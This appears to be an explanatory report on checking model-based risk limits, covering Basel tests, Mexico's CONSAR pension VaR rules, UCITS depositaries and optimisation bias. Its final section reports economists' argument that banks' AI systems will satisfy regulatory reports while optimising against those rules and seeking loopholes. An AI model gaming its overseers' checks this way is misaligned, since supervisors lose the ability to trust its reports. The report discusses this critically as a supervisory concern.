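A bank often uses one set of software to price its positions every day and another to estimate their risk. The risk model may simplify, for example by treating a company's bond as if it moved exactly with a bond index. The profit-and-loss attribution test takes the same unchanged positions and compares the daily gains and losses calculated by the risk model with those from the pricing system. Under the Basel standard, each trading desk should have a rank correlation of at least 0.8 between the two series and similar distributions for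 both. The test can reveal a risk missing from the model before it causes a large loss.

The test can penalise desks that hedge well. Suppose a desk's daily gains and losses have a standard deviation of €100 million and the risk model's errors have a standard deviation of €10 million. The correlation between the desk's results and the model's is above 0.99. If the desk hedges away nine tenths of its market risk and the model's errors stay the same size, the correlation falls to about 0.7 and the desk fails. According to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), several desks have struggled to pass for reasons that may be unrelated to defects in their models.

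The bank produces both series, so the test is not an independent measurement. If traders influence the prices, as they did in JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, a risk model that matches those prices can still pass the test.

### The output floor

Under an output floor, supervisors limit how far a bank's own figure can fall below the result of a standard formula. If $U$ is the bank's total risk-weighted assets with its own models and $S$ is the total under the standard formulas, the bank must use

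$$\max(U,\;x\,S)$$

The Basel standard sets $x$ at 72.5 percent, a level that the EU is phasing in. If the standard total is €100 billion, a bank whose models give €60 billion must use €72.5 billion, and gains nothing by lowering its estimate to €50 billion. A bank whose models give €90 billion can still benefit from understating its risk by up to €17.5 billion.

The floor applies to the bank's total, so a bank can report low figures for one business if its figures for others are high enough. If the standard formulas give €900 billion for loans and €100 billion for trading, the floor is €725 billion. A bank whose own models give €700 billion for loans can then report as little as €25 billion for trading without falling below the floor.

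In the earlier example, the manager calculated an expected relative volatility of 0.89 percent and the checker calculated 1.55 percent. If the floor were applied to that mandate with $x$ at 72.5 percent, the binding figure would be 1.12 percent, which is below the limit of 1.25 percent even though the checker's figure is above it. If the owner wants the checker's figure to bind whenever it is higher, $x$ has to be 100 percent.

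According to Mondaq's *Loosening the Reins*, large US banks must already calculate their capital requirement by two methods and apply the higher result.

### The rules at the end of 2026

The EU has applied most of its current capital law, including the output floor, since January 2025. It has twice postponed the new market-risk rules, which contain the attribution test, and they are now due on 1 January 2027. In June 2026 the Commission adopted an act that would soften these rules until the end of 2029. Until then, banks would run the attribution test only for monitoring, and failing it would not directly affect their capital requirements.

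The act would also let a bank whose requirement rises under the new rules cancel the increase. In simplified form, the EBA (2026) gives the calculation as

$$\text{requirement}=\frac{\text{old requirement}}{\text{new requirement}}\times\text{new requirement}=\text{old requirement}$$

A bank that needs €100 million under the old rules and €130 million under the new ones would therefore hold €100 million. The EBA's guidance is to apply the multiplier so that the output floor does not change this result. Only banks that would otherwise need more capital can use the multiplier, so a bank whose requirement falls to €80 million keeps the reduction. The Commission argues that the relief protects European banks against competitors in countries that have delayed or weakened the same rules. In August 2026 the European Parliament and the Council of member states were still examining the act.

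Banks that choose the multiplier must keep calculating and reporting both requirements, so supervisors at least get two figures for the same portfolio. But the common-portfolio exercise is shrinking. The EBA collected no data from internal models in 2026 because it expected most banks that use them to switch to the standard approach.

According to the Commission, the UK should apply the new standard approach to market risk from 2027 and the new internal-model rules from 2028.

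The US went further in its proposal of 19 March 2026. According to Orrick (2026), the largest banks would make one calculation instead of two, and the approaches based on their internal models would disappear. The change is less complete for trading, where Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026) describes "a more restrictive hybrid approach". In early December, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected final rules by the end of the year, according to Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026). The proposal would cut large banks' capital requirements by about 5 percent, whereas a 2023 draft would have raised them by up to 20 percent. So a standard formula can be stricter or more lenient than the models it replaces, depending on how regulators calibrate it.

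### What own models are good for

Standard formulas also distort banks' behaviour. If every company loan has the same risk weight, a bank needs no more capital to lend to a struggling company than to a sound one, and it can charge the struggling one more interest. A bank's own model can distinguish between the two because the bank knows its borrowers. For trading, a formula with fixed correlations may lower the capital requirement too little for a good hedge or too much for a bad one.

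Banks' estimates do contain information. In its summary of the credit-risk results, the EBA (2026) reports some correlation between estimated default probabilities and average default rates over ten years. Plosser and Santos found that the estimates of well-capitalised banks explained loan prices better than those of banks short of capital. A bank's model is therefore most informative when the bank has little reason to distort it.

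Banks' results agree more closely when they use standard formulas instead of their own models, but that doesn't make the results accurate. In the EBA's 2025 exercise, dispersion was 8 percent for the main part of the standard approach to market risk and 14 percent for VaR.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025), in *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, favour simpler rules such as the leverage ratio, which compares capital with total exposure and ignores how risky each asset is. The leverage ratio is close to a holdings-based rule and has the same weakness, because a bank can replace safe assets with risky ones without changing the ratio. The German evidence is a strong argument against letting a bank's own estimate alone set its capital requirement, but a weaker one against using the estimate at all. A fund's owner could let the manager choose investments with its own model and require a separate calculation,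 by a method the manager can't change, to decide whether the portfolio is within its limits.

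## Outside checks on Mexican pension funds and European retail funds

Mexico's pension regulator, CONSAR, already checks a model-based limit in roughly this way. Since 1997, employees in the private formal sector have had to save for retirement in individual accounts, which private managers known as Afores invest. CONSAR sets a VaR limit for every fund the Afores run, and by 2008 it was recalculating each fund's VaR every day.

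*Mexican Pension Funds* (CONSAR, 2008) explains why CONSAR supervises the managers so closely. Saving is compulsory, most savers do not react to returns, and for many of them the account is their only financial asset. A manager who takes too much risk therefore has little reason to fear losing customers. Between 2001 and 2004, CONSAR replaced a cap on the portfolio's average maturity with the VaR limit. Average maturity applies only to bonds, whereas VaR covers every holding, including shares and derivatives. Around the same time, CONSAR removed cruder rules, such as a requirement to hold at least 65 percent in government bonds.

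### Who supplies the inputs

The Afore controls few of the inputs to its own VaR. The table combines CONSAR's description with a case study by the International Organisation of Pension Supervisors (IOPS, 2012), whose figures date from May 2011.

| Part of the check | Who provides it | Who else checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | CONSAR's board | Nobody |
| Positions | The Afore | CONSAR, against the central securities depository |
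| Prices and price scenarios | Independent price vendors | The banking and securities commission, which oversees their valuation methods |
| VaR | The Afore, daily | CONSAR, daily |

An Afore can comment on a vendor's valuation method but can't replace the vendor's price with its own. All Mexican funds of the same type also have the same limit and method, which determines in advance whose figure is binding.

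CONSAR can't detect a wrong price history by recalculation alone, because it uses the same vendors' data as the Afore. Its software offers some protection by also valuing portfolios from theoretical formulas and flagging large deviations. According to IOPS, CONSAR also compares the official VaR with one from a Monte Carlo simulation, which generates artificial market movements and adjusts faster when volatility changes.

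In March 2008 CONSAR let each Afore offer five types of fund instead of two, with more freedom for younger workers. The funds' one-day VaR limits range from 0.6 percent of assets for the most conservative to 2 percent for the most aggressive. An Afore must also calculate how a new position would change a fund's VaR before buying it, so the limit works as a pre-trade check.

### A historical simulation with ten days

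CONSAR uses historical simulation, which doesn't require a covariance matrix or assume that returns follow a bell curve. The vendor applies the market movements of each past day to today's prices. In CONSAR's example, the interest rate on a Mexican treasury bill is 7 percent today, and on one past day it rose from 6.5 to 7 percent, a factor of 1.077. Multiplying today's rate by that factor gives 7.54 percent, which would lower the price of a 91-day bill by 0.13 percent. Repeating this for every instrument and every past day gives a list of gains and losses on the current portfolio, and VaR is one of the largest losses on that list.

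A hypothetical fund holds 100 million pesos, with 20 million in shares and 80 million in bonds. Its value at risk (VaR) is the second-worst result in the latest eight days, and its VaR limit is 1 percent.

| Day | Shares | Bonds | Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5% | −0.2% | −0.46% |
| 2 | +1.0% | +0.1% | +0.28% |
| 3 | −3.0% | −0.5% | −1.00% |
| 4 | +0.5% | +0.2% | +0.26% |
| 5 | −2.0% | −0.4% | −0.72% |
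| 6 | +2.0% | −0.1% | +0.32% |
| 7 | −0.5% | +0.1% | −0.02% |
| 8 | +1.5% | +0.2% | +0.46% |
| 9 | −6.0% | −1.0% | −2.00% |
| 10 | −5.0% | −0.5% | −1.40% |

After day 8 the fund's VaR is 0.72 percent. Two bad days then replace days 1 and 2 in the history, and VaR rises to 1.40 percent. The fund is now over its limit although the manager has not traded. (The example ignores the small change in the fund's weights after the falls.)

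In 2008 CONSAR measured value at risk (VaR) as the 13th-worst result in 500 days. It called this a 95 percent confidence level, although 13 of 500 is only 2.6 percent, because it had divided the 5 percent equally between large losses and large gains. The level for losses alone was therefore about 97.5 percent. A programmer who coded "95 percent" in the usual way would have taken the 25th-worst result. In CONSAR's illustrative list of results, that would have cut the reported VaR by more than half, since the 13th-worst loss is 0.72 percent and the 20th-worst is already down to 0.33 percent. CONSAR avoided the ambiguity by also stating the rank.

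The limit also does not cap what savers can lose. In February 2008 CONSAR estimated how much the larger of the two types of fund that then existed would lose if markets moved as they had in Mexico's 1994 crisis. It estimated a loss of 123 billion pesos out of 759 billion, or about 16 percent, spread over the weeks of the crisis.

### What follows a breach

A fund that exceeds its VaR limit must change its portfolio until it complies, a process CONSAR calls recomposition. Whether the Afore must also pay for any loss depends on what caused the breach. To determine this, CONSAR recalculates the VaR of the previous day's portfolio with the new day's scenarios. If that portfolio would have been within the limit, the manager's trades caused the breach and the Afore is liable. In the example, the old portfolio's VaR of 1.40 percent also exceeds the limit, so market movements caused the breach.

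This test has the advantage of needing no evidence about motives, but it is lenient towards a manager who has deliberately run the fund just below the limit. A small rise in volatility will then cause a breach for which the Afore owes nothing.

Each Afore must invest its own capital, equal to 0.8 percent of the funds' assets, in the funds it manages. Under CONSAR's rules, this reserve automatically goes toward compensation when a breach caused by the Afore leads to a loss. The Afore then has 45 days to rebuild the reserve. CONSAR can also impose fines, and after repeated breaches it can suspend the Afore or withdraw the Afore's permission to trade complex securities.

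### Selling in late 2008

A fund excused from liability still had to recompose its portfolio. The manager in the example could bring the VaR back to 1 percent by selling 8 million pesos of shares, 40 percent of the fund's shareholding, and keeping the proceeds in cash. Selling bonds would be a much slower way to comply, because on day 10, the scenario that sets the VaR, selling a million pesos of shares reduces the fund's loss ten times as much as selling a million pesos of bonds.

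Now suppose that every fund in the country has a similar portfolio, and that their combined sales push shares down another 6 percent and bonds another 1 percent. Adding this day, day 11, to the history raises the VaR of the fund that has just complied to 1.52 percent. To comply again by selling shares, the fund would have to cut its holding from 12 million pesos to about 3.3 million. CONSAR's real method reacted more slowly, because a fund breached its limit only once the losses in 13 of the 500 scenarios exceeded it.

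In April 2008 CONSAR listed herd behaviour among the possible drawbacks of a VaR limit, but said there had been no evidence of it so far, even under stress. It had also chosen a one-day horizon partly to avoid abrupt portfolio changes. Over ten-day periods, one lasting fall in prices could appear in as many as ten VaR scenarios instead of one.

The financial crisis tested the limit within months. The funds lost money for six consecutive months before recovering in December 2008, according to *Situación financiera de las Afores a diciembre de 2008* (2009), a bulletin from the Centro de Estudios de las Finanzas Públicas, the research centre of Mexico's lower house. In late October 2008, CONSAR spokeswoman Vanessa Rubio announced a change to the rules on recomposing portfolios. BNamericas' *Regulator to allow Afores to recompose investment portfolios* (2008) reports that each Afore would have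 to give CONSAR a plan for adjusting its portfolio. Rubio said the change would let the Afores adjust faster and buy longer-term securities. In March 2010 she said the scheme had worked well, but gave a different purpose for it, which was to spare the Afores from having to sell securities when volatility was high.

According to other accounts, some funds did sell. *VaR to the rescue…or not* (The Spaulding Group, 2010) quotes a news story in which Alejandro Werner, then deputy finance minister, said the VaR rules had "exacerbated losses by forcing funds to sell their riskiest assets". LatinFinance reported that at the end of 2008 many funds had to sell at depressed prices or ask for special permission to exceed the limit. In *Imposible, evitar minusvalías en Afore* (Chávez Meza, 2010), Israel Nájera, an academic at the Monterrey Institute of Technology, said CONSAR had given special permission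 to prevent a mass sale.

These statements make it likely that the limit forced some sales, though none includes an amount. Managers have reason to blame strict limits because they gain from looser ones, but Werner was criticising his own government's rules. Heavy withdrawals often force ordinary investment funds to sell, but they are a less likely explanation here because the savings were compulsory. The claim that every fund sold at once is overstated, since some had permission to keep their assets. So although CONSAR's limit was exact and independently measured, it became negotiable when enforcing it would have done the most harm.

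VaR would also have risen in 2008 if ten managers had each used their own model, so independent measurement did not cause the selling. Their figures would probably have risen at different speeds, though, and some managers might have found reasons to delay. A common calculation removes those differences, so funds with similar holdings reach the limit together. The damage then depends on how close the funds were to the limit beforehand and how quickly they have to comply.

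A crash in share prices raises a fund's VaR but moves the fund further below a simple cap on shares. If share prices fall by 30 percent and bonds hold their value, a fund with 20 percent in shares has about 15 percent in them afterwards.

CONSAR's liability test suggests a less disruptive way to enforce VaR limits. If the market causes a breach, the regulator could forbid trades that raise VaR further and give the fund months to get back under the limit. Making a fund recompose its portfolio immediately does less harm when the manager caused the breach, because other funds are unlikely to be selling for the same reason.

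### A limit that moves with the market

In February 2010 CONSAR instead let the VaR calculation adjust to volatility. The calculation was by then using 1,000 days of history. The limits stayed the same, but the rank of the loss that counts as VaR could now change. According to IOPS, the rule depends on a benchmark portfolio for each type of fund, which holds as many Mexican shares as regulations allow and invests the rest in government bonds.

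Let $K$ be the rank, which cannot fall below 26, and let $B$ be the number of the benchmark's 1,000 scenarios with losses above the limit. The slack is

$$H=K-B$$

CONSAR raises $K$ by 5 if the slack is below 3, or if the slack is below 5 and more than five of the latest 30 scenarios exceed the limit. It lowers $K$ by 5 if the slack is above 15 and fewer than five of the latest 60 scenarios exceed the limit. CONSAR announces any change a day before it takes effect.

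Suppose $K$ is 26 and $B$ is 22, with six of the 22 in the latest 30 days. The slack is 4, so $K$ rises to 31. If the turmoil continues and $B$ reaches 29, the slack is 2 and $K$ rises to 36. A fund's VaR is now its 36th-worst result instead of its 26th-worst, so the fund can have up to 35 scenarios above the limit without a breach. In the ten-day example, using the third-worst result instead of the second-worst lowers the fund's VaR from 1.40 to 1.00 percent, and the manager doesn't have to sell anything.

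A change of model also lowered JPMorgan's VaR while the bank was over its limit. The Mexican rule is safer because CONSAR published it in advance, it works in both directions, and it is triggered by a portfolio that no manager controls. An Afore doesn't get a looser limit by taking more risk than its competitors. Enrique Solórzano, investment director of ING's Afore, told Chávez Meza that the basic formula had not changed and that CONSAR had only added exceptions for extreme volatility.

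Nájera was more critical. He argued that the special permissions had damaged CONSAR's image, and that it had adjusted the calculation so that funds would appear to comply the next time. He has a point about appearances, since a fund with the same holdings in the same market can now be compliant where it was once in breach. But the automatic rule also replaces private requests to the regulator. Everyone can calculate how much relief the funds are getting, and each fund of the same type gets the same amount.

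The relief may last for years, because a bad day stays in the history for 1,000 trading days (about four years) and $K$ can't start to fall until the slack exceeds 15. The same bad days also keep each fund's calculated losses high, which offsets some of the relief.

Managers can also take more risk beforehand if they know the limit will loosen in a crisis. Nick Chamie of RBC Capital Markets expected the funds to buy longer-term bonds because the limit "won't force them to liquidate", according to CIO's *Mexico Loosens Rules for Pension Funds* (2010). The funds had room to take more risk, since in early 2010 the most aggressive type could put 30 percent in shares but held only 20.8 percent. CONSAR wanted to encourage investment in shares, and with the VaR change it also let the Afores buy shares in individual Mexican companies instead of whole indices.

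### Measures that joined VaR

CONSAR has since added conditional VaR, also called expected shortfall. It had considered doing so in 2008 because VaR ignores the size of losses beyond its threshold. At that time, the average fund, weighted by size, had a VaR of 0.65 percent and a conditional VaR of 0.92 percent.

CONSAR also defines a "differential" of conditional VaR, which isolates the effect of derivatives:

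$$\Delta=\text{CVaR}(\text{whole portfolio})-\text{CVaR}(\text{portfolio without derivatives})$$

If a fund's conditional VaR is 0.9 percent with its derivatives and 0.6 percent without them, the differential is 0.3 percentage points. A fund without derivatives always has a differential of zero, so a limit on the differential could never force it to sell its shares in a crash. For the same reason, the limit doesn't restrain a fund that takes too much risk through ordinary shares or long-term bonds.

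In 2019 Mexico converted the pension funds into target-date funds, which reduce risk as a generation of workers approaches retirement. *Mexican Target-Date Funds Behind the Scenes* (Martínez Ramírez, 2020), an undergraduate thesis, reports that the new funds still faced strict VaR and conditional VaR limits. Martínez Ramírez simulated the savings of 10,000 workers and found that looser limits would produce larger pensions. He proposed letting the limits vary with market conditions as well as age. The simulation follows individual workers' savings, so it can't show whether looser limits would prevent the funds from selling together.

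A later amendment, CONSAR (2022), requires funds to keep enough liquid, high-quality assets to meet potential payments on derivatives, which should reduce the need to sell other holdings quickly. CONSAR (2024) introduced a reference portfolio, and a policy on the maximum deviation from it, for the additional funds that Afores offer alongside the basic ones. Mayer Brown's *Mexican retirement funds financial regulations amended* dates that amendment to 16 February 2024. Even in a volatile market, such a limit mainly constrains funds whose investments differ greatly from the reference portfolio.

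### Depositaries and European retail funds

European retail funds that meet a common EU standard, known as UCITS, can also use VaR to limit the exposure they take on through derivatives. The limit is either absolute or relative to a reference portfolio, much as it is for American funds under Rule 18f-4. The management company runs the model. In Spain, the securities regulator CNMV (2011) created two confidential reporting forms for funds that measure their exposure this way. The regulator can see from the forms what the manager calculated, but it would also need the positions and the scenarios to repeat the calculation, as CONSAR does.

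The main outside check on a UCITS is its depositary, usually a bank, which keeps the fund's assets apart from the manager's. European law requires the depositary to refuse instructions that would break the law or the fund's rules, and to monitor whether the fund stays within its investment limits.

How independently the depositary can check a limit depends on the type of limit. For a cap on listed shares in one company, it can count the shares in its own records and buy price data elsewhere. For an unlisted company, it may have to start with a valuation from the manager or its agents. Model-based limits are harder still, because confirming only that the manager ran its value-at-risk model and got a figure below the cap does not verify the fund's risk.

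Even a simple count of holdings can mislead if it depends on how they are classified, as the case of the Woodford Equity Income Fund shows. This British UCITS stopped withdrawals in June 2019 because it could not sell assets quickly enough to pay departing investors. It had invested heavily in unlisted companies, and UCITS rules cap such holdings. Some of these companies had then listed shares on the Guernsey exchange, where the shares rarely traded. The listings took the shares out of the capped category but did not make them much easier to sell.

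Suppose a fund of £1,000 million may hold at most 10 percent in unlisted shares but holds £120 million of them, or 12 percent. If companies accounting for £40 million of those shares obtain a listing, the fund's unlisted holdings fall to 8 percent. A depositary that accepts the listing as sufficient will correctly calculate this figure and report that the fund complies. If investors then withdraw £300 million and the manager pays them by selling shares in large listed companies, the £80 million still classed as unlisted becomes 11.4 percent of the fund, which breaches the cap again. Holdings that are hard to sell, including the newly listed ones, have risen from 12 to 17 percent of the fund.

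To catch this, the depositary would need a rule about how long a holding takes to sell. If a fund owns 5 million shares of a company and could sell 10,000 a day without moving the price much, selling them all would take 500 trading days, wherever the company is listed. The depositary would have to assume how much the market can absorb, but it can make the estimate from trading records without asking the manager.

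## Optimised portfolios judged by a known risk model

An Afore that can calculate a fund's VaR before trading can also run the calculation thousands of times to find the portfolio with the highest expected return within the VaR limit. The calculated VaR of that portfolio will tend to be too low, even if nobody falsifies anything. An optimiser tends to select positions whose risk the model underestimates, so a model can be right on average for arbitrary portfolios and still understate the risk of the one the optimiser picks.

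### Why the chosen portfolio looks too safe

Peter Shepard's *Second Order Risk* (2009) demonstrates this with two assets that both have a true volatility of 10 percent. (Shepard was a researcher at MSCI Barra, which sells risk models.) A manager estimates each asset's volatility from ten past returns and buys the one that looks safer. If the estimates are 8 and 11 percent, the manager buys the first asset and forecasts a risk of 8 percent. Over many repetitions, the manager's forecasts average 8.7 percent. An investor who always holds the first asset also makes forecasting errors, but they are unbiased.

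In half of the repetitions, the two investors hold the same asset and have the same data, but their best forecasts differ because only the manager chose the asset for its low estimate. This makes mandates harder to check by software, since a list of holdings doesn't show how the manager chose them.

The bias grows with the number of assets because the optimiser has more ways to combine them into hedges that worked in the past by luck. According to *Cleaning large correlation matrices* (2016), as the number of assets approaches the number of days of data, the estimated risk of the optimised portfolio falls to zero while its true risk grows without bound.

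### Shepard's formula

Suppose a manager estimates the covariance matrix from $T$ days of returns on $N$ assets, with $T$ larger than $N$. The returns are independent and follow a bell curve, and the estimate $\hat\Sigma$ is unbiased, so it equals the true matrix $\Sigma$ on average. Given a list of expected returns $\alpha$, the positions with the best ratio of expected return to estimated risk are proportional to

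$$x=\hat\Sigma^{-1}\alpha$$

For a fund with a benchmark, $x$ is the difference between the fund's weights and the benchmark's. The variance according to the model and the true variance are

$$x'\hat\Sigma x=\alpha'\hat\Sigma^{-1}\alpha\qquad\qquad x'\Sigma x=\alpha'\hat\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma\,\hat\Sigma^{-1}\alpha$$

The inverse of the estimate appears once in the first expression and twice in the second, so estimation errors raise the true variance more. Shepard uses the known averages for matrices of this kind, dropping small terms:

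$$E[\hat\Sigma^{-1}]\approx\frac{\Sigma^{-1}}{1-N/T}\qquad\qquad E[\hat\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma\,\hat\Sigma^{-1}]\approx\frac{\Sigma^{-1}}{(1-N/T)^3}$$

The true variance is therefore about $1/(1-N/T)^2$ times the reported variance. Taking the square root gives

$$\text{true volatility}\approx\frac{\text{reported volatility}}{1-N/T}$$

With 100 assets and 250 days, the divisor is 0.6. A manager who reports an expected relative volatility of 1.25 percent, Norway's limit, therefore has a true relative volatility of about 2.1 percent.

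Part of the gap is extra risk the manager took because of the noise. A manager who knew the true matrix could have had the same expected return with a volatility of about 1.6 percent, according to the formulas in *Financial Applications of Random Matrix Theory* (2009).

Shepard tested the formula on US stocks over the ten years to April 2009. The standard forecasts were too low for optimised portfolios, and the corrected ones were nearly as accurate as forecasts for random portfolios of the same stocks. In *Spurious Information in Large Markets*, Rice (2026) found a larger gap for 49 US industries between 1990 and 2026. Portfolios that minimised variance over the previous 250 days had a realised variance 2.06 times the forecast, while the formula predicted 1.55 times. The corresponding ratios for volatility are 1.44 and 1.24. Rice attributes the excess to heavy tails and changing markets.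 Even estimators designed to remove noise forecast too little variance. When they used 500 days of data, realised variance was about 1.5 times the forecast.

Commercial models reduce the problem by estimating covariances between a few dozen common factors instead of thousands of shares. The number of factors then replaces $N$ in the formula, so with 50 factors and 200 observations, true factor volatility is still a third higher than reported. Shepard also tested a Barra model with 98 factors and 156 weeks of data, and found that the optimised portfolios were about twice as volatile as forecast.

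More data does not help if the manager and the risk model define a factor differently. If the model measures how cheap a share is by book value and the manager uses earnings, the optimised portfolio will contain a large bet on the difference between the two definitions, because the model has no factor for that difference and assigns the bet almost no common risk.

Caps on individual holdings leave an optimiser less room to exploit such errors, so the bias should be smaller for a fund with many caps. Shepard found that his correction still worked with a few constraints, but he had no general formula for many. Applying the correction to an index fund would also be unfair, because the fund's reported volatility has no such bias.

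### What a separate model buys

If a checker estimates its own covariance matrix from 250 other days, and the manager does not use that matrix to choose the portfolio, the checker's figure will average the true 2.1 percent. Under the same assumptions, its relative standard error is $1/\sqrt{2\times250}$, or about 4.5 percent, however many assets there are. A typical result would be between 2.0 and 2.2 percent, which is clearly above the limit.

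The checker has to use different days from the optimiser, because another vendor's prices for the same year contain the same lucky hedges. In one test, *Noisy Covariance Matrices and Portfolio Optimization II* gives alternate days of a price history to the optimiser and uses the rest to measure realised risk. A checker could split the history the same way, but the manager can see the prices for all the days.

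If the manager also knows the checker's matrix, the bias returns. The manager can make the checker's limit a constraint in the optimisation, and the best portfolio is then proportional to the product of the inverse of the checker's matrix and $\alpha$. The checker will calculate a volatility of 1.25 percent, but the true volatility is again about 2.1 percent. A manager who doesn't control the model can't change it as JPMorgan changed its own, but can still fit the portfolio to it.

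### Publishing the model or hiding it

An owner has good reasons to publish the model. The manager can test orders before sending them, a legislature can have the figures recalculated, and outsiders can find the checker's mistakes. With a hidden model, the manager may breach a limit it could not calculate, and nobody can tell whether the checker applied the rule correctly.

A secret risk model also tends to become known over time. A portfolio's variance is a weighted sum of the entries in the covariance matrix, and a matrix for 100 assets has 5,050 different entries. A manager who learns the exact volatility of 5,050 suitably varied portfolios can solve for the whole matrix. At one report per trading day, this would take about 20 years, but if the checker answers pre-trade questions about hypothetical orders, software could do it in an afternoon. Answering only "pass" or "fail" would slow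 the manager down but not prevent this, so the checker would also have to limit the number of questions.

An owner who publishes everything can instead use several models and judge the portfolio by the highest volatility any of them reports. A manager who knows all the models has to satisfy them together, which is roughly the same as optimising against the average of their matrices. Two models based on separate 250-day periods then work like one model based on 500 days. When the reported volatility is 1.25 percent, the true volatility is about 2.1 percent with one model, 1.6 percent with two and 1.4 percent with four. Four models based on the same 250 days would reduce it much less. Separate periods require older data, which may describe markets that no longer exist. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) similarly recommends that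 financial authorities avoid depending on a single AI system by running alternatives from several vendors, trained on different data.

Another compromise is to publish the limit and the method but draw the scenarios after the trade. The checker then generates 500 random market movements, calculates the portfolio's volatility and publishes the scenarios so that anyone can repeat the calculation. The manager can't fit the portfolio to scenarios that don't exist yet. The sampling error is about 3 percent, so a manager who wants a 95 percent chance of passing has to aim for a volatility of about 1.19 percent instead of 1.25. But if the scenarios come from a published covariance matrix, the manager can optimise against that matrix, and every draw will contain its errors. New market returns don't have this weakness, because nobody knows them when the manager chooses the portfolio.

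### Comparing realised and forecast volatility

Shepard measures the accuracy of forecasts with what he calls the bias statistic. Each day's return is divided by the volatility forecast the day before, and the statistic is the standard deviation of the results:

$$B=\text{standard deviation of }\frac{R_{t+1}}{\hat\sigma_t}$$

Here $\hat\sigma_t$ is the one-day volatility forecast and $R_{t+1}$ is the next day's return, measured relative to the benchmark if the limit is on relative volatility. $B$ should be 1 if the forecasts are right, and 1.67 in the example with 100 assets and 250 days. The test works even if the portfolio and the forecasts change daily, and the checker doesn't need a risk model.

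How long the test takes depends on the ratio $R$ of true to forecast volatility. If returns are independent and follow a bell curve, a one-sided test that wrongly accuses an honest manager 5 percent of the time and detects a dishonest or mistaken one 80 percent of the time needs about

$$n\approx\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2}{2(\ln R)^2}$$

trading days.

| True volatility divided by forecast | True volatility if the report says 1.25% | Trading days needed |
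|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 1.38% | 340 |
| 1.25 | 1.56% | 62 |
| 1.67 | 2.08% | 12 |
| 2.00 | 2.50% | 7 |

Over 12 days, the checker would question the manager if $B$ exceeded 1.32, and over 340 days if it exceeded 1.06. The test is faster than counting VaR exceptions because it uses the size of every return. It also makes a false forecast harder to sustain, because a low forecast reported to stay under the limit will make $B$ too high, and a high forecast reported to keep $B$ down will breach the limit.

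Real market returns have heavier tails than a bell curve, so the test needs more days. At a kurtosis of 6 (a bell curve has 3), it needs about two and a half times as many, or 30 instead of 12 and 850 instead of 340. Repeating a 12-day test all year would give an honest manager about a two in three chance of at least one false alarm. The owner would need a stricter threshold for repeated tests, which means waiting longer.

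Changes in market volatility are a bigger problem. In Shepard's data, even random portfolios had a $B$ above 1 when volatility was rising, and a $B$ consistently below 1 from 2001 to early 2007. A checker can allow for this by comparing the manager's $B$ with that of random portfolios of the same assets, calculated with the same model. *Is the empirical out-of-sample variance an informative risk measure* (Bodnar, Parolya and Thorsén, 2021) also supports using a relative measure, and shows that realised variance alone can be misleading for large portfolios.

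The checker can also look for a model's weak spots before the manager exploits them. *Excess Out-of-Sample Risk and Fleeting Modes* (2022) describes a test that rescales combinations of assets so that each has a forecast variance of 1, then looks for combinations with a much higher variance in a later period. With 25 assets, a long history and 100 later days, chance alone should produce variances between 0.25 and 2.25. An optimiser could use a combination above that range to hide risk, so the owner could cap the fund's exposure to it.

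### Larger losses in the worst markets

A VaR limit can encourage a manager to take losses in extreme markets even if the model is perfect. In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, Basak and Shapiro study a manager who maximises the expected utility of final wealth under a cap on the probability that wealth ends below a floor. The manager insures the fund against moderate losses but leaves it exposed in the worst markets, where protection is most expensive.

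Suppose a fund starts with €100 million and may have at most a 1 percent chance of ending below €90 million. Its manager has logarithmic utility and can buy protection against each outcome separately.

| Market | Probability | Final value without the limit | Final value with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95% | €101.2 million | €101.0 million |
| Bad | 4% | €85.0 million | €90.0 million |
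| Disaster | 1% | €70.0 million | €69.8 million |

Without the limit, the fund has a 5 percent chance of ending below the floor. The manager raises the value in a bad market to €90 million and accepts slightly lower values in the other two cases. The fund now complies, because only a disaster takes it below the floor.

In Basak and Shapiro's calculations, a manager with a VaR limit loses 1 to 10 percent more in the worst markets than a manager without a limit. Losses under the VaR limit are often two to ten times as large as under a limit on expected losses. The manager with a VaR limit may also hold more shares than an unrestricted manager when markets are falling, in the hope of a recovery that would bring the fund back to the floor.

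These are theoretical results for prices that move without jumps. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) added jumps and found that the manager then insures against more of the bad outcomes, which makes the problem smaller.

The test of realised volatility would miss this behaviour, because the daily forecasts can be accurate while the fund remains exposed to a disaster. A disaster with a 1 percent chance of happening in any quarter has about a 95 percent chance of not happening during a 340-day test. A limit on expected shortfall, like those in Norway and Mexico, gives the manager a reason to care about the size of extreme losses. But Shepard expects optimisation bias to be worse for measures of extreme losses, since rare events are the hardest to estimate. An owner could add holdings-based limits on common ways of taking these risks, such as selling options that pay out in a crash.

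### AI that optimises against the rules

Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada expect AI to make both problems worse. Their paper *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (2025) argues that banks' AI systems will produce the reports regulators require while they "optimise against those very requirements". For example, a bank could use AI to find derivatives that provide the same leverage as a loan but count for less under the leverage ratio. In an article for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), they add that penalties and bonus clawbacks do not deter an algorithm. An owner would therefore have to rely more on hard blocks than on deterrence.

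They also predict that AI will smooth small shocks and amplify large ones, because many similar systems will either absorb a shock together or sell together. Daily volatility would then fall while extreme losses became more likely. A test of realised volatility would show this as an improvement.

Danielsson and Uthemann offer arguments and hypothetical examples, not measurements. Their claim about optimising against rules is better supported, because Shepard's ordinary optimiser already exploits a model's errors even when nobody intends to deceive. AI would also search for contract terms and loopholes to exploit. In their 2023 paper, Danielsson and Uthemann are more optimistic about routine supervision, where data is plentiful and the rules change slowly. Checking a fund's mandate is more like that work than like preventing a financial crisis.

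Their proposed remedy is a direct link through which a supervisor's AI can query a bank's AI about how it would react to a shock. A fund's owner could likewise test the manager's system with a hypothetical crash to see what it would sell. The result is useful only if the system behaves the same way in a real crash.

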